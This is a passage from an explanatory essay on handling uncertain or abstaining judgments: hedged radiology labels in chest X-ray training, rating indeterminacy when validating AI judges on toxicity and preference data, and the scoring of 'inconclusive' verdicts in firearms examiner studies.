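The fourth treatment replaces each uncertain label with an estimate from a network trained earlier on only the definite labels. If the estimate is 0.6, then *y* = 0.6 and the loss is 0.70. The loss is lowest when *p* is also 0.6. The radiologist's hedge determines which labels get replaced but doesn't affect their new values.

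The fifth treatment keeps "uncertain" as a third class. For each finding, the network estimates three probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the actual label. If it estimates 0.2 for negative, 0.5 for positive and 0.3 for uncertain, an uncertain label has a loss of −ln 0.3, or 1.20. In testing, the researchers dropped the uncertain probability and rescaled the other two, which makes the positive score in this example 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. The network therefore learned to predict when a report would be uncertain, which reward models in preference training generally don't do, but the results don't show how good those predictions were.

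### Results by finding

Irvin and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from 200 patients. Three radiologists graded each finding as present, likely, unlikely or absent. The researchers counted "present" and "likely" as positive and took the majority vote, so no finding in the test set was labeled "uncertain".

They measured performance with AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for confidence scores. Here it is the chance that an image with the finding scores higher than an image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best score in each row is in bold.

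| Finding | Ignore | Count as negative | Count as positive | Relabel | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.818 | 0.811 | **0.858** | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | **0.854** |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | **0.939** | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | **0.941** | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | **0.936** |
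| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.894 | **0.895** |

The averages are almost identical, so no method is clearly best overall. For each finding, the researchers tested whether the best method beat the worst, and only two differences were statistically significant. Counting uncertain labels as positive beat counting them as negative for atelectasis, and keeping them as a third class beat ignoring them for an enlarged heart. The low score for consolidation when uncertain labels count as positive may well be real, but 200 patients were too few to establish that.

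### Why the best treatment depends on the finding

Irvin and colleagues attribute these results to how radiologists write reports. They expect that "possible atelectasis" usually describes the finding the radiologist thinks is most likely, so a positive label fits. Reports also often say that an area may be "atelectasis versus consolidation". The software marks both findings as uncertain, but the panel often decided that such images showed atelectasis and no consolidation. Much of the uncertainty about heart size concerns borderline cases, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". A separate class lets the network treat these as borderline.

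These explanations came after the results, but a later study provides a way to check them. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, used 500 Stanford X-rays that a panel of five radiologists had judged without seeing the reports. Another set of labels came from a radiologist who read only the report summaries, which removes the software's mistakes. The researchers calculated agreement twice, first setting every uncertain label to the panel's verdict and then setting every one to the opposite. Together with their counts of disagreements, these scores are enough to work out how often the panel saw each finding after each kind of report:

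| Finding | Report says present | Report is uncertain | Report says absent or doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 29 of 60 (48%) | 49 of 88 (56%) | 75 of 352 (21%) |
| Edema | 41 of 90 (46%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 26 of 386 (7%) |
| Pleural effusion | 88 of 153 (58%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 of 323 (3%) |
| Enlarged heart | 46 of 61 (75%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 101 of 429 (24%) |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 13 of 18 (72%) | 17 of 38 (45%) | 223 of 444 (50%) |

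For atelectasis and edema, the panel saw the finding about as often after a hedged report as after a definite one, and counting "uncertain" as positive scored best. For pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, the rate after hedged reports fell between the rates for the other two groups, and treating "uncertain" as a third class scored best. This match is rough, because there were few hedged reports for any finding except atelectasis.

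The last row concerns the cardiomediastinum, the heart and the structures around it in the middle of the chest. The panel saw enlargement slightly less often when the report hedged than when it denied enlargement or didn't mention it. Counting these hedges as positive should therefore make a classifier worse, and it seems to have done so. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, trained classifiers on the software's labels and tested them on the same 500 X-rays. For this finding, AUROC was 0.69 with doubt counted as negative and 0.30 with doubt counted as positive, far worse than guessing. Across eight findings the averages were 0.84 and 0.79, but without the cardiomediastinum they would be nearly equal (0.857 and 0.863). Counting doubt as positive again did better for atelectasis (0.75 against 0.70) and edema (0.91 against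 0.88).

### Softer labels

A label of 0 or 1 is too strong if about half of hedged findings are present. Pham, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies*, applied label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with less extreme ones. The positive version replaced each uncertain label with a random number between 0.55 and 0.85. Because the loss is linear in the label, these random labels have the same average effect as a fixed label of 0.70, so training pulls the estimate towards 0.70 instead of 1. The negative version used numbers between 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15.

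On the 200-patient set, smoothing raised the average AUROC from 0.860 to 0.874 when uncertain labels counted as positive and from 0.858 to 0.871 when they counted as negative. Ignoring the uncertain labels gave 0.863. The gains varied by finding, and consolidation got slightly worse with smoothed positives. Pham and colleagues chose the smoothing ranges by trial and acknowledge that they can't clearly justify them. They also used the same range for every finding, even though a hedge implies different probabilities for different findings.

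In *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images*, Agarwal and Sinha (2025) changed each uncertain label to positive or negative at random, which on average is like using a label of 0.5. They report good results, but they also changed other parts of the training and don't directly compare their method with older ways of handling uncertain labels.

Another option is to learn from data how to treat an uncertain label. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the panel's verdict on one finding from the report labels for all 14. Compared with the better of the two fixed rules (all doubt positive or all doubt negative), this raised the average F1 from 0.54 to 0.65. The score rose for atelectasis (0.52 to 0.63) but fell for edema (0.53 to 0.47). The model also corrected for findings that reports leave out, so only part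 of the gain comes from better handling of doubt. Fitting it requires a set of images that a panel has already judged.

More recent methods take the report's wording into account. *Rep-GLS* (2025) smooths labels more strongly when the report sounds less certain. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used four language models to rank hedging phrases from "less likely" to "most likely", then converted the ranks to probabilities using two radiologists' ratings of the phrases at either end. Across 2,066 hedged statements, the implied probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.89, differences that are lost when every statement gets the same "uncertain" label.

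Radiologists also hedged about some findings far more than others. They hedged 49% of their statements about pneumonia, 38% of those about atelectasis and 1% of those about pneumothorax (air around the lung), which they mostly mentioned to rule out. The probabilities assigned to hedged phrases describe how likely a finding sounds to a reader. Hedged statements about pleural effusion had an average probability of 0.47, but the Stanford panel saw an effusion in only 21% of hedged cases. The reports came from different hospitals, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat the wording as a reliable guide to how likely the finding is.

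### Checking hedged reports against CT scans

A panel that looks at the same X-ray can have the same difficulties as the first radiologist. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead checked X-ray reports against CT scans, which are three-dimensional and much more detailed. They found 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital for patients who also had a CT scan within 12 hours, and treated the CT report as the correct answer. To turn the phrases radiologists use to express certainty into probabilities, they used a survey in which 142 radiologists said how they interpreted each one.

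Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly", meaning that the findings were present more often than the phrase implies, and overconfident when they used phrases such as "likely". The pattern varied between radiologists, some of whom favoured "may" and others "likely". It also varied by disease. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, which supports counting uncertain atelectasis labels as positive. For edema, Wang and colleagues recommend replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may", so the case for counting uncertain labels as positive is weaker.

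The CT check has its own weaknesses. CT reports also contain hedges, and the language model that extracted findings from both kinds of report made some errors. Patients who need both scans within 12 hours are also probably not typical.

### Did the doubt fall on the right images?

The training experiments show how to use a radiologist's doubt once it has been expressed, but not whether radiologists expressed doubt about the images they would otherwise have misread. A network could benefit from handling uncertain labels well even if most of the wrong labels were definite. The CT comparison measures whether the phrases are calibrated, which is also different from abstention recall.

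Measuring recall would require the radiologist's best guess for every hedged finding, which the reports don't contain. But the 500 Stanford X-rays give an upper limit on recall. For atelectasis, 106 unhedged reports disagreed with the panel, 31 by stating the finding and 75 by denying or omitting it. Even if the radiologist's guess would have been wrong in all 88 hedged cases, those cases would make up only 88 of 194 disagreements, or 45%. For an enlarged heart, the limit is 10 of 126, or 8%.

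But many of these disagreements have causes other than misreading. Jain and colleagues point out that reports on intensive-care patients often leave out an enlarged heart because it isn't clinically relevant for them. The original radiologists could also use the patient's history and earlier scans, which the panel never saw. The low limits therefore show that most conflicts between reports and images involve labels other than "uncertain", but they don't distinguish errors the radiologist failed to notice from findings the radiologist saw and chose not to mention.

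## Toxicity ratings: when more than one answer is reasonable

There may be no single right answer to whether an online comment is toxic, whereas a lung is either collapsed or not, even if radiologists disagree about the X-ray. A rater can fully understand a sarcastic remark and still think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and study what happens when raters must pick one answer anyway and researchers use those answers to choose an AI judge.

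They trace the condition to two causes: missing context, which they call "ambiguity", and an incomplete definition of what is being rated, which they call "vagueness". Confusingly, Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for roughly the second cause and "impossibility" for the first.

The toxicity ratings come from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from a discussion platform. Raters could call a comment very toxic, toxic or not toxic, or answer "hard to say". According to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that distributes the dataset, a comment's toxicity score is the fraction of raters who assigned the label. A "hard to say" answer therefore lowers the score as much as a "not toxic" answer. If four of ten raters answer "toxic", two "not toxic" and four "hard to say", the comment scores 0.4, although four of the six raters who made a judgment called it toxic.

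### Forced choice and response sets

Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice with asking raters to mark every option that could reasonably apply. The options a rater marks are their response set. With "toxic" and "not toxic" on offer, the possible sets are toxic only, not toxic only, and both. A model links the two kinds of rating:

O = F E θ*

Here θ* is the share of raters who would mark each response set if they did the task carefully. E, the error matrix, gives the chance that a rater who should mark one set actually marks another. F, the forced-choice matrix, gives the chance that raters with a given set choose each option when they can pick only one. O is the resulting split of forced answers, which is usually all that a dataset contains.

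With two options, the last step is simple arithmetic. Let *t* be the share of raters who mark toxic only, *b* the share who mark both, and *f* the chance that a rater who finds both reasonable picks "toxic" when forced. Then:

share of forced "toxic" answers = *t* + *f* × *b*

Suppose *f* is ½ and two groups of raters each see a different comment. The first comment depends on slang that its raters don't know. Anyone who knew the slang would call the comment toxic, but these raters guess, and half guess wrong. (The error matrix was designed for lapses such as overlooking an option, but it can also represent guesses.) The second comment is a sarcastic remark that every rater understands and thinks could reasonably be rated either way.

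| | Unknown slang | Sarcastic remark |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the raters would mark with full understanding | 100% toxic only | 100% both |
| Sets they actually mark | 50% toxic only, 50% not toxic only | 100% both |
| Forced answers | 50% toxic, 50% not toxic | 50% toxic, 50% not toxic |
| Share whose set includes "toxic" | 50% | 100% |

The forced answers are identical, since 0.5 + ½ × 0 equals 0 + ½ × 1, but the first group can't tell, while the second can and sees two acceptable answers. More raters wouldn't help, because one observed share can't determine both *t* and *b*. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced answers reveal the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the instructions state what to pick when several options are reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option works if the instructions reserve it for this case, which makes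 "maybe" a verdict, much like a tie.

Response sets don't fully separate the two groups either. Raters who don't know the slang can't rule out either option, so some would probably mark both, as the second group would. The scheme doesn't give human raters an "I can't tell" option, so a form would need to add one. If the raters guess and mark one option each, their 50/50 split would look the same as a split between two camps with settled, opposing views. To tell guesses from convictions, a researcher would need gold items or some other test of whether the raters understood the comment.

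### How the wrong AI judge can win

Researchers usually validate an AI judge by checking how often it matches the answer most human raters pick when forced to choose one. Suppose every human rater thinks a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic, but 80% pick "not toxic" when forced, perhaps because they only accuse people when they are sure. Judge X also rates both answers as reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge Y rates only "not toxic" as reasonable.

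Judge Y matches the human majority on this comment and Judge X doesn't, even though X shares the raters' view of the comment and Y missed a reading that all of them saw. This matters if a platform wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic. The platform would remove this comment if it used the human response sets or Judge X's, but would leave it up if it used Judge Y's. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to treat such comments. Users can do that only if the ratings record that both answers were reasonable.

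### Testing the effect on real ratings

The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Besides rating toxicity, the tasks include judging the quality of news summaries and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected with the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

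The researchers collected both forced answers and response sets from each AI judge, prompting it ten times per item for each. The human raters had only given forced answers, so the researchers simulated their response sets using β, the chance that a rater who picked the negative option would have included the positive one in their set. If 40% of raters pick "toxic" and β is 0.3, the share whose sets include "toxic" is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 58%. A platform with a 50% threshold for removing comments would therefore keep the comment if it used the forced answers (40%) but remove it if it used the response sets (58%).

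The study varied the human β over the range measured in the AI judges. At each value, it compared ways of choosing a judge by how well the chosen judge made the same keep-or-remove decisions as people and how well it estimated how common a property such as toxicity is. For each option on each item, the recommended method compares the share of human response sets that include the option with the share of the judge's response sets that do, and penalises the squared difference.

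In an August 2025 version with eight models, forced-choice agreement on toxicity ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second worst. Against the simulated response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. On one of the sentence tasks, a standard forced-choice measure picked the same judge as the practical test. But on summary fluency, a forced-choice measure picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by an additional 28 percentage points, even with the human β set to zero. The error arose because the AI judges themselves resolved "both" in different ways, with estimated β on that task ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

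Comparing the full split of forced answers, instead of only the majority answer, worked nearly as well as the recommended method until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Researchers who already have a forced-choice dataset can estimate β by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing β exactly.

These results show that forced choice can badly mislead, but not how often it does, because nobody measured the human β. The simulation also uses the same β for every item in a task, although a rater who rejects "toxic" for a friendly greeting is surely less likely to consider that label reasonable than a rater who rejects it for a borderline insult. The toxicity test used comments on which raters had shown low agreement, where the effect should be largest. Because the dataset merges "not toxic" with "hard to say", β for toxicity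 has to cover both raters who saw two reasonable answers and raters who couldn't judge. The models tested are now old, but newer ones wouldn't fix the problem, because it lies partly in the human ratings.

### Disagreement as a substitute for abstention

If a form has no "can't judge" option, a researcher can give each item to several raters and treat a split vote as a warning. The advantage over abstention is that raters don't need to notice their own doubts. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time on yes/no items and make errors independently. When one of them is wrong, the other two are both wrong only 4% of the time, so split votes would flag 96% of that rater's errors. The invented evaluator in the first section caught only 45% by abstaining. However, 48% of all items would produce a split vote and need further review.

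That calculation assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters don't share the same errors. The first assumption is doubtful for toxicity. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of comments. A lack of competence is unlikely to explain disagreement about so many comments.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of human preferences between chatbot replies. Four annotators compared each pair of replies in MultiPref, and three to five scored each reply in HelpSteer2. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless they all reported a tie or only a slight preference. It found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original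 release of HelpSteer2 had excluded pairs with high disagreement, so its users would have seen little of this disagreement.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded the causes. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
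| Different readings of an unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators can disagree about which reply is better without lacking any skill. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in style, complexity or how annotators read the prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements.

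Disagreement between annotators is a poor sign that a comparison is beyond their competence. Annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs, and errors played a part in 14% of those, or about 5.5% of all pairs. The equivalent figure for HelpSteer2 is 5.8%. A researcher who treated every diverging pair as beyond the annotators' ability would mostly be flagging differences of taste or interpretation. Even some of the error cases may not involve a failure of skill, since two annotators can notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

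These percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed their categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and when three of them independently coded 50 more from each, their agreement was moderate (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). The coding could also miss disagreements caused by a lack of competence. An annotator who can't check an explanation of quantum mechanics may choose the longer one, and someone reading the pair later would attribute the disagreement to length.

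Reward models trained in the standard way don't preserve the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref majority votes, it gave its preferred reply an average probability of 0.80 on diverging pairs and 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on every individual vote lowered both figures to about 0.67. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each reply distinguished the two kinds of pair better. Standard AI judges also picked a winner on diverging pairs, which penalised models for asking what an unclear prompt meant. Other AI judges are designed to predict where people will disagree.

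Changing the task may show why raters disagree. Civil Comments raters didn't see the post that a comment was replying to. If a split vote disappears once raters see that post, missing context was the cause. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that raters called more comments toxic when they had context. But ratings also differed with the raters' gender, age and political orientation, and extra context may not remove those differences. If neither context nor a clearer definition of toxicity resolves a disagreement, the raters probably hold different values. Disagreement that goes away when raters consult an expert or a reference answer is better evidence of limited competence.

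Sorting disagreements does not catch items on which raters agree but are wrong. If a share *p* of raters would give the right verdict on a yes/no item, two raters chosen at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 82% whether nine raters in ten are right or nine in ten are wrong, and 50% for an evenly split question of taste. A persuasive error that fools almost everyone therefore produces as much agreement as an easy item, and a check for disagreement will flag the question of taste instead.

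Small panels weaken the signal further. Three of the 11 tasks in the Guerdan study had only three human ratings per item, and when opinion on an item is evenly split, three raters will all agree by chance a quarter of the time. Better statistics can reduce the number of raters needed, but they help little on yes/no forms. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes and tried to predict the spread of opinion from a few answers. On a five-point scale, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than a simple average. When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the saving almost vanished.

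## Firearms examiners: whether an "inconclusive" counts as an error

Whether two bullets came from the same gun is a matter of fact, whereas people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic without anyone being wrong. Researchers who fire the bullets themselves know the answer, so they can check every definite verdict a firearms examiner gives. But researchers disagree about how to score an answer of "inconclusive". The scoring rule matters in court because the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision lists a technique's error rate among the things judges should consider before admitting scientific evidence.

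### How examiners reach a verdict

An examiner typically compares a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with test shots from a suspect's gun. The examiner first checks the "class" characteristics, which all guns of one design share, such as the calibre and the number of grooves in the barrel. If these match, the examiner uses a microscope to compare the "individual" characteristics, the fine marks left by imperfections in a particular gun.

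Most US examiners report their verdicts on a scale that the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), their main professional body, adopted in 1992. "Identification" means that the marks agree well enough to have come from the same gun, and "elimination" means that they differ significantly. The scale also has three intermediate grades of inconclusive for items with matching class characteristics. Grade A is for some agreement between the individual marks, but too little for an identification. Grade B is for marks that are too few or too poor to show agreement or disagreement. Grade C is for some disagreement between the individual marks, but too little for an elimination.

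### A test of 173 examiners

*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a large test of firearms examiners by the FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers mailed packets of bullets and cartridge cases to 173 volunteer examiners, who made 20,130 comparisons. The accuracy results come from the first 8,640, and the rest were repeats. In each comparison, the examiner had one questioned item and two items known to come from a single gun. About a third of the questioned items came from that gun, and the rest from another gun of the same make and model. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition to make comparison difficult.

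| | Identification | Inconclusive A | Inconclusive B | Inconclusive C | Elimination | All inconclusives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 76.6% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 20.5% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 9.4% | 29.8% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 65.5% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 74.4% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 23.9% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 6.2% | 22.5% | 21.9% | 48.5% | 50.6% |

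Chumbley and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate (identifications of items from different guns) at 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. They estimate the false-negative rate (eliminations of items from the same gun) at 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. These figures differ slightly from the table because they come from a statistical model in which each examiner can have a different error rate. Thirteen of the 173 examiners made almost half of the errors.

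False-positive rates were low, but when the bullets came from different guns, examiners correctly eliminated them about a third of the time and answered "inconclusive" about two-thirds of the time.

### One set of answers, three error rates

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns and report 10 false identifications, 490 eliminations and 500 inconclusives. Counting inconclusives as correct gives an error rate of 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Leaving them out gives 10 out of 500, or 2%, and counting them as errors gives 510 out of 1,000, or 51%.

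The first and last figures are bounds on the error rate if examiners had been forced to choose. If they had eliminated all 500 inconclusive pairs, they would have made only the 10 errors already counted. If they had wrongly identified all 500, they would have made 510. The 2% figure is the error rate under forced choice if the inconclusive pairs were no harder than the others, because examiners would then have made 10 more errors on those 500 pairs. Treating the inconclusive pairs as no harder is the "missing at random" assumption from the first section, and it is doubtful here because examiners are supposed to answer "inconclusive" when the marks are poor.

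The same three rules give these error rates for the counts that Chumbley and colleagues report:

| | Inconclusives count as correct | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Bullets, same gun | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

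The published rates follow the first rule. Chumbley and colleagues include inconclusives in the total without calling them correct, so each one lowers the error rate as much as a correct elimination would.

The bounds for different guns are too wide to be much use, but the three grades can help narrow them. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) describes grade A as leaning towards identification and grade C as leaning towards elimination. For bullets from different guns, examiners leaned the wrong way 268 times and the right way 745 times. They were wrong 26% of the time when they leaned, compared with 2% when they gave a definite verdict. If they had been forced to choose and had got 26% of all the inconclusive pairs wrong, their error rate would have been about 18%.

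The leanings also give a rough estimate of abstention recall, the share of potential errors that examiners avoided by answering "inconclusive". For bullets from different guns, there were 268 wrong leanings and 20 false identifications, a recall of 93%. For bullets from the same gun, there were 36 wrong leanings and 41 false eliminations, a recall of 47%. For cartridge cases, the figures were 87% and 47%. So examiners seem to have avoided most of the errors that could convict an innocent person, but only about half of those that could clear a guilty one.

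These estimates are rough. Nobody asked the examiners for a forced verdict, and the recall calculation leaves out the pairs graded B, where they leaned neither way. An examiner who worries about convicting an innocent person might also eliminate a grade A pair if forced to choose.

### The critics: some inconclusives are mistakes

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive can be correct or incorrect. If the marks are good enough to settle the question, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made a mistake. They propose that a panel of independent experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, should determine which pairs really are inconclusive.

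The concern is that examiners can get a low error rate by answering "inconclusive" on hard items. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, give the extreme example of a method that always returns "inconclusive", which has an error rate of 0% and is useless. More realistically, an examiner might answer "inconclusive" on difficult pairs in a test but give definite verdicts on similar pairs in criminal cases. The test would then not measure the examiner's error rate on those pairs.

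*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) analyses a 2023 proficiency test that shows how much the scoring of inconclusives can matter. The test was run by Collaborative Testing Services, a company that tests forensic laboratories. Examiners compared four bullets with test shots from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and almost everyone eliminated it. On the other three, 19% of verdicts were false identifications, 32% were eliminations and 48% were inconclusive. The company counted eliminations as correct, and also accepted inconclusives because they were the most common answer. If the inconclusives are left out, more than a third of the verdicts on those three bullets were wrong.

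An AFTE committee that investigated the false identifications concluded in November 2024 that they were genuine mistakes by examiners. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Another had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed that the laboratory no longer allowed it, so gave the nearest definite verdict. This accidental forced choice suggests that at least some inconclusive answers would be errors if examiners had to give a definite verdict.

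AFTE had never treated an inconclusive as an error, but its committee now advised laboratories to check whether inconclusives are appropriate and to take corrective action if they aren't. Scurich and Albright welcome this but point out that the committee gave no criteria for deciding whether an inconclusive is appropriate.

Expert panels wouldn't fully solve this problem, because they can be wrong. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) cites a study of palm prints in which 45 identifications conflicted with a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

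### The defenders: some evidence can't support a verdict

Monson and colleagues at the FBI, who wrote the peer-reviewed account of the 173-examiner study, reject the idea that an inconclusive is an error. They note that a bullet can hit a wall, corrode or pick up dirt, and that hard metal may take few marks. They argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't be false, and that adding inconclusives to false identifications would mix a serious mistake with a response that incriminates nobody.

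The 2023 proficiency test provides some support for their point about evidence. A member of the AFTE committee bought two copies of the test and found that the bullets in one were marked well enough for definite verdicts, while those in the other weren't, even though the same guns had fired both sets. Two examiners could therefore be right to give different answers to the same test question.

*Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory to defend inconclusives. Chow's rule, from the first section, illustrates the reasoning. If a false identification is 50 times as bad as an inconclusive, an examiner should identify a bullet only when at least 98% sure. An examiner who is 90% sure should answer "inconclusive", even though an identification would probably be right.

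But this defence makes it harder to use inconclusives to find the limits of an examiner's skill, because an inconclusive may show caution about the consequences of an error rather than an inability to judge the marks. One participant in the 2021 study was very hesitant to eliminate a bullet despite being "very confident" that it came from a different gun. The examiner didn't know whether one shot or 5,000 had been fired between the questioned bullet and the test shots, and the marks a gun leaves can change with use.

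In casework, examiners can often fire the gun again and may know roughly when the crime took place. Many participants complained that they had neither advantage in the study, and some laboratories don't allow eliminations without this information. About 7% of the examiners worked under a stricter policy that never allows elimination on individual marks, so that policy alone could explain only a small part of the 65.5% inconclusive rate for bullets from different guns.

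*Blind testing in firearms* (2022), which describes a laboratory's quality control programme, takes a position between the two camps. It compares an inconclusive to a toxicology result below the detection limit, where the instrument can't measure the amount of a substance. But it also recommends that the laboratory investigate an inconclusive as a possible error when the test's designers intended a definite answer. This seems sensible, because the investigation can show whether the marks were poor, a policy prevented a verdict or the examiner missed something.

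The dispute has also reached the courts. *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025), a filing in an Iowa appeal, cites both Dror and Scurich's paper and the FBI study.

### Do examiners abstain more in tests than at work?

In the 2021 study, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 46% of comparisons. The 79 examiners in *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* reported medians of 65% identifications, 12% eliminations and 20% inconclusives in their casework. Cuellar (2025), in *The Neglected Error*, concludes that we can't assume examiners are as careful to avoid false identifications in casework as they are in studies.

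Examiners abstain less on pairs from the same gun, and casework may contain more of these pairs than the study did. This could explain the gap only if nearly all casework pairs came from the same gun, because even for those pairs the study's inconclusive rates were 20.5% and 23.9%. That seems unlikely, since examiners say they eliminate 12% of pairs in casework.

Differences in difficulty probably explain more of it. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from guns that had circulated among the public. Half the pairs came from the same gun, and examiners called 21.1% of all pairs inconclusive, close to the figure for casework. These examiners were also in a study, so being tested doesn't by itself produce a rate of 46%.

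The design of a test can also change how often people abstain. Cuellar reproduces a table of older firearms studies from a 2016 report by US presidential science advisers. In four studies where every item had a match somewhere in the set, examiners called 0.2% of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive. In two studies where some items had no match, they called 34% and 42% inconclusive. When every item has a match, an examiner can choose the closest one and rule out the rest, even if the marks alone wouldn't justify a verdict.

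Incentives may matter too. Participants in the 2021 study faced no penalty for answering "inconclusive", whereas in a real case a detective or prosecutor may be waiting for an answer. Crowd-work researchers have designed payment rules that make abstaining worthwhile only when workers are unsure. To separate these effects, laboratories would need to include pairs with known answers in ordinary casework without telling the examiners. The survey can't separate them because it relies on examiners' own estimates of what they report.

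### When examiners see the same pair twice

If inconclusives reflect the quality of the marks, an examiner who sees the same pair again should usually give the same answer. The FBI and Ames researchers tested this by relabelling items and sending them back to 105 of the examiners, with at least one other mailing in between. Dorfman and Valliant reproduce the results for bullets from different guns. With the three grades of inconclusive combined, they were:

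| First verdict | Number | Identification second time | Inconclusive second time | Elimination second time | Unsuitable second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (wrong) | 19 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 1,165 | 6 | 1,026 | 125 | 8 |
| Elimination (right) | 640 | 1 | 121 | 514 | 4 |

Examiners repeated 88% of their inconclusives, although they chose the same grade only 58% of the time. They later gave definite verdicts on 131 pairs they had first called inconclusive, and 125 were correct. This partly supports the critics, since the examiners could evidently have decided at least some of these pairs. But the 131 were probably among the easier inconclusive pairs, so the examiners' 95% accuracy on them doesn't show how well they would have done on the other 1,034.

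The false identifications were much less stable. Examiners repeated only 2 of the 19 and changed 11 to "inconclusive" and 6 to "elimination". A blind second look by the same examiner would therefore have raised doubts about 17 of the 19 errors, but also about 126 of the 640 correct eliminations, so laboratories would have many false alarms to resolve.

The 88% figure makes inconclusives look more consistent than they are. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to nearly everything will repeat most of those answers whatever the bullets look like. To allow for this, statisticians calculate the "expected agreement", how often an examiner's two answers would match if they were unrelated but the examiner used each verdict as often as before. With the three grades of inconclusive counted as one, expected agreement for bullets from different guns averaged 77.0%. Actual agreement was only slightly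 higher, at 82.5%.

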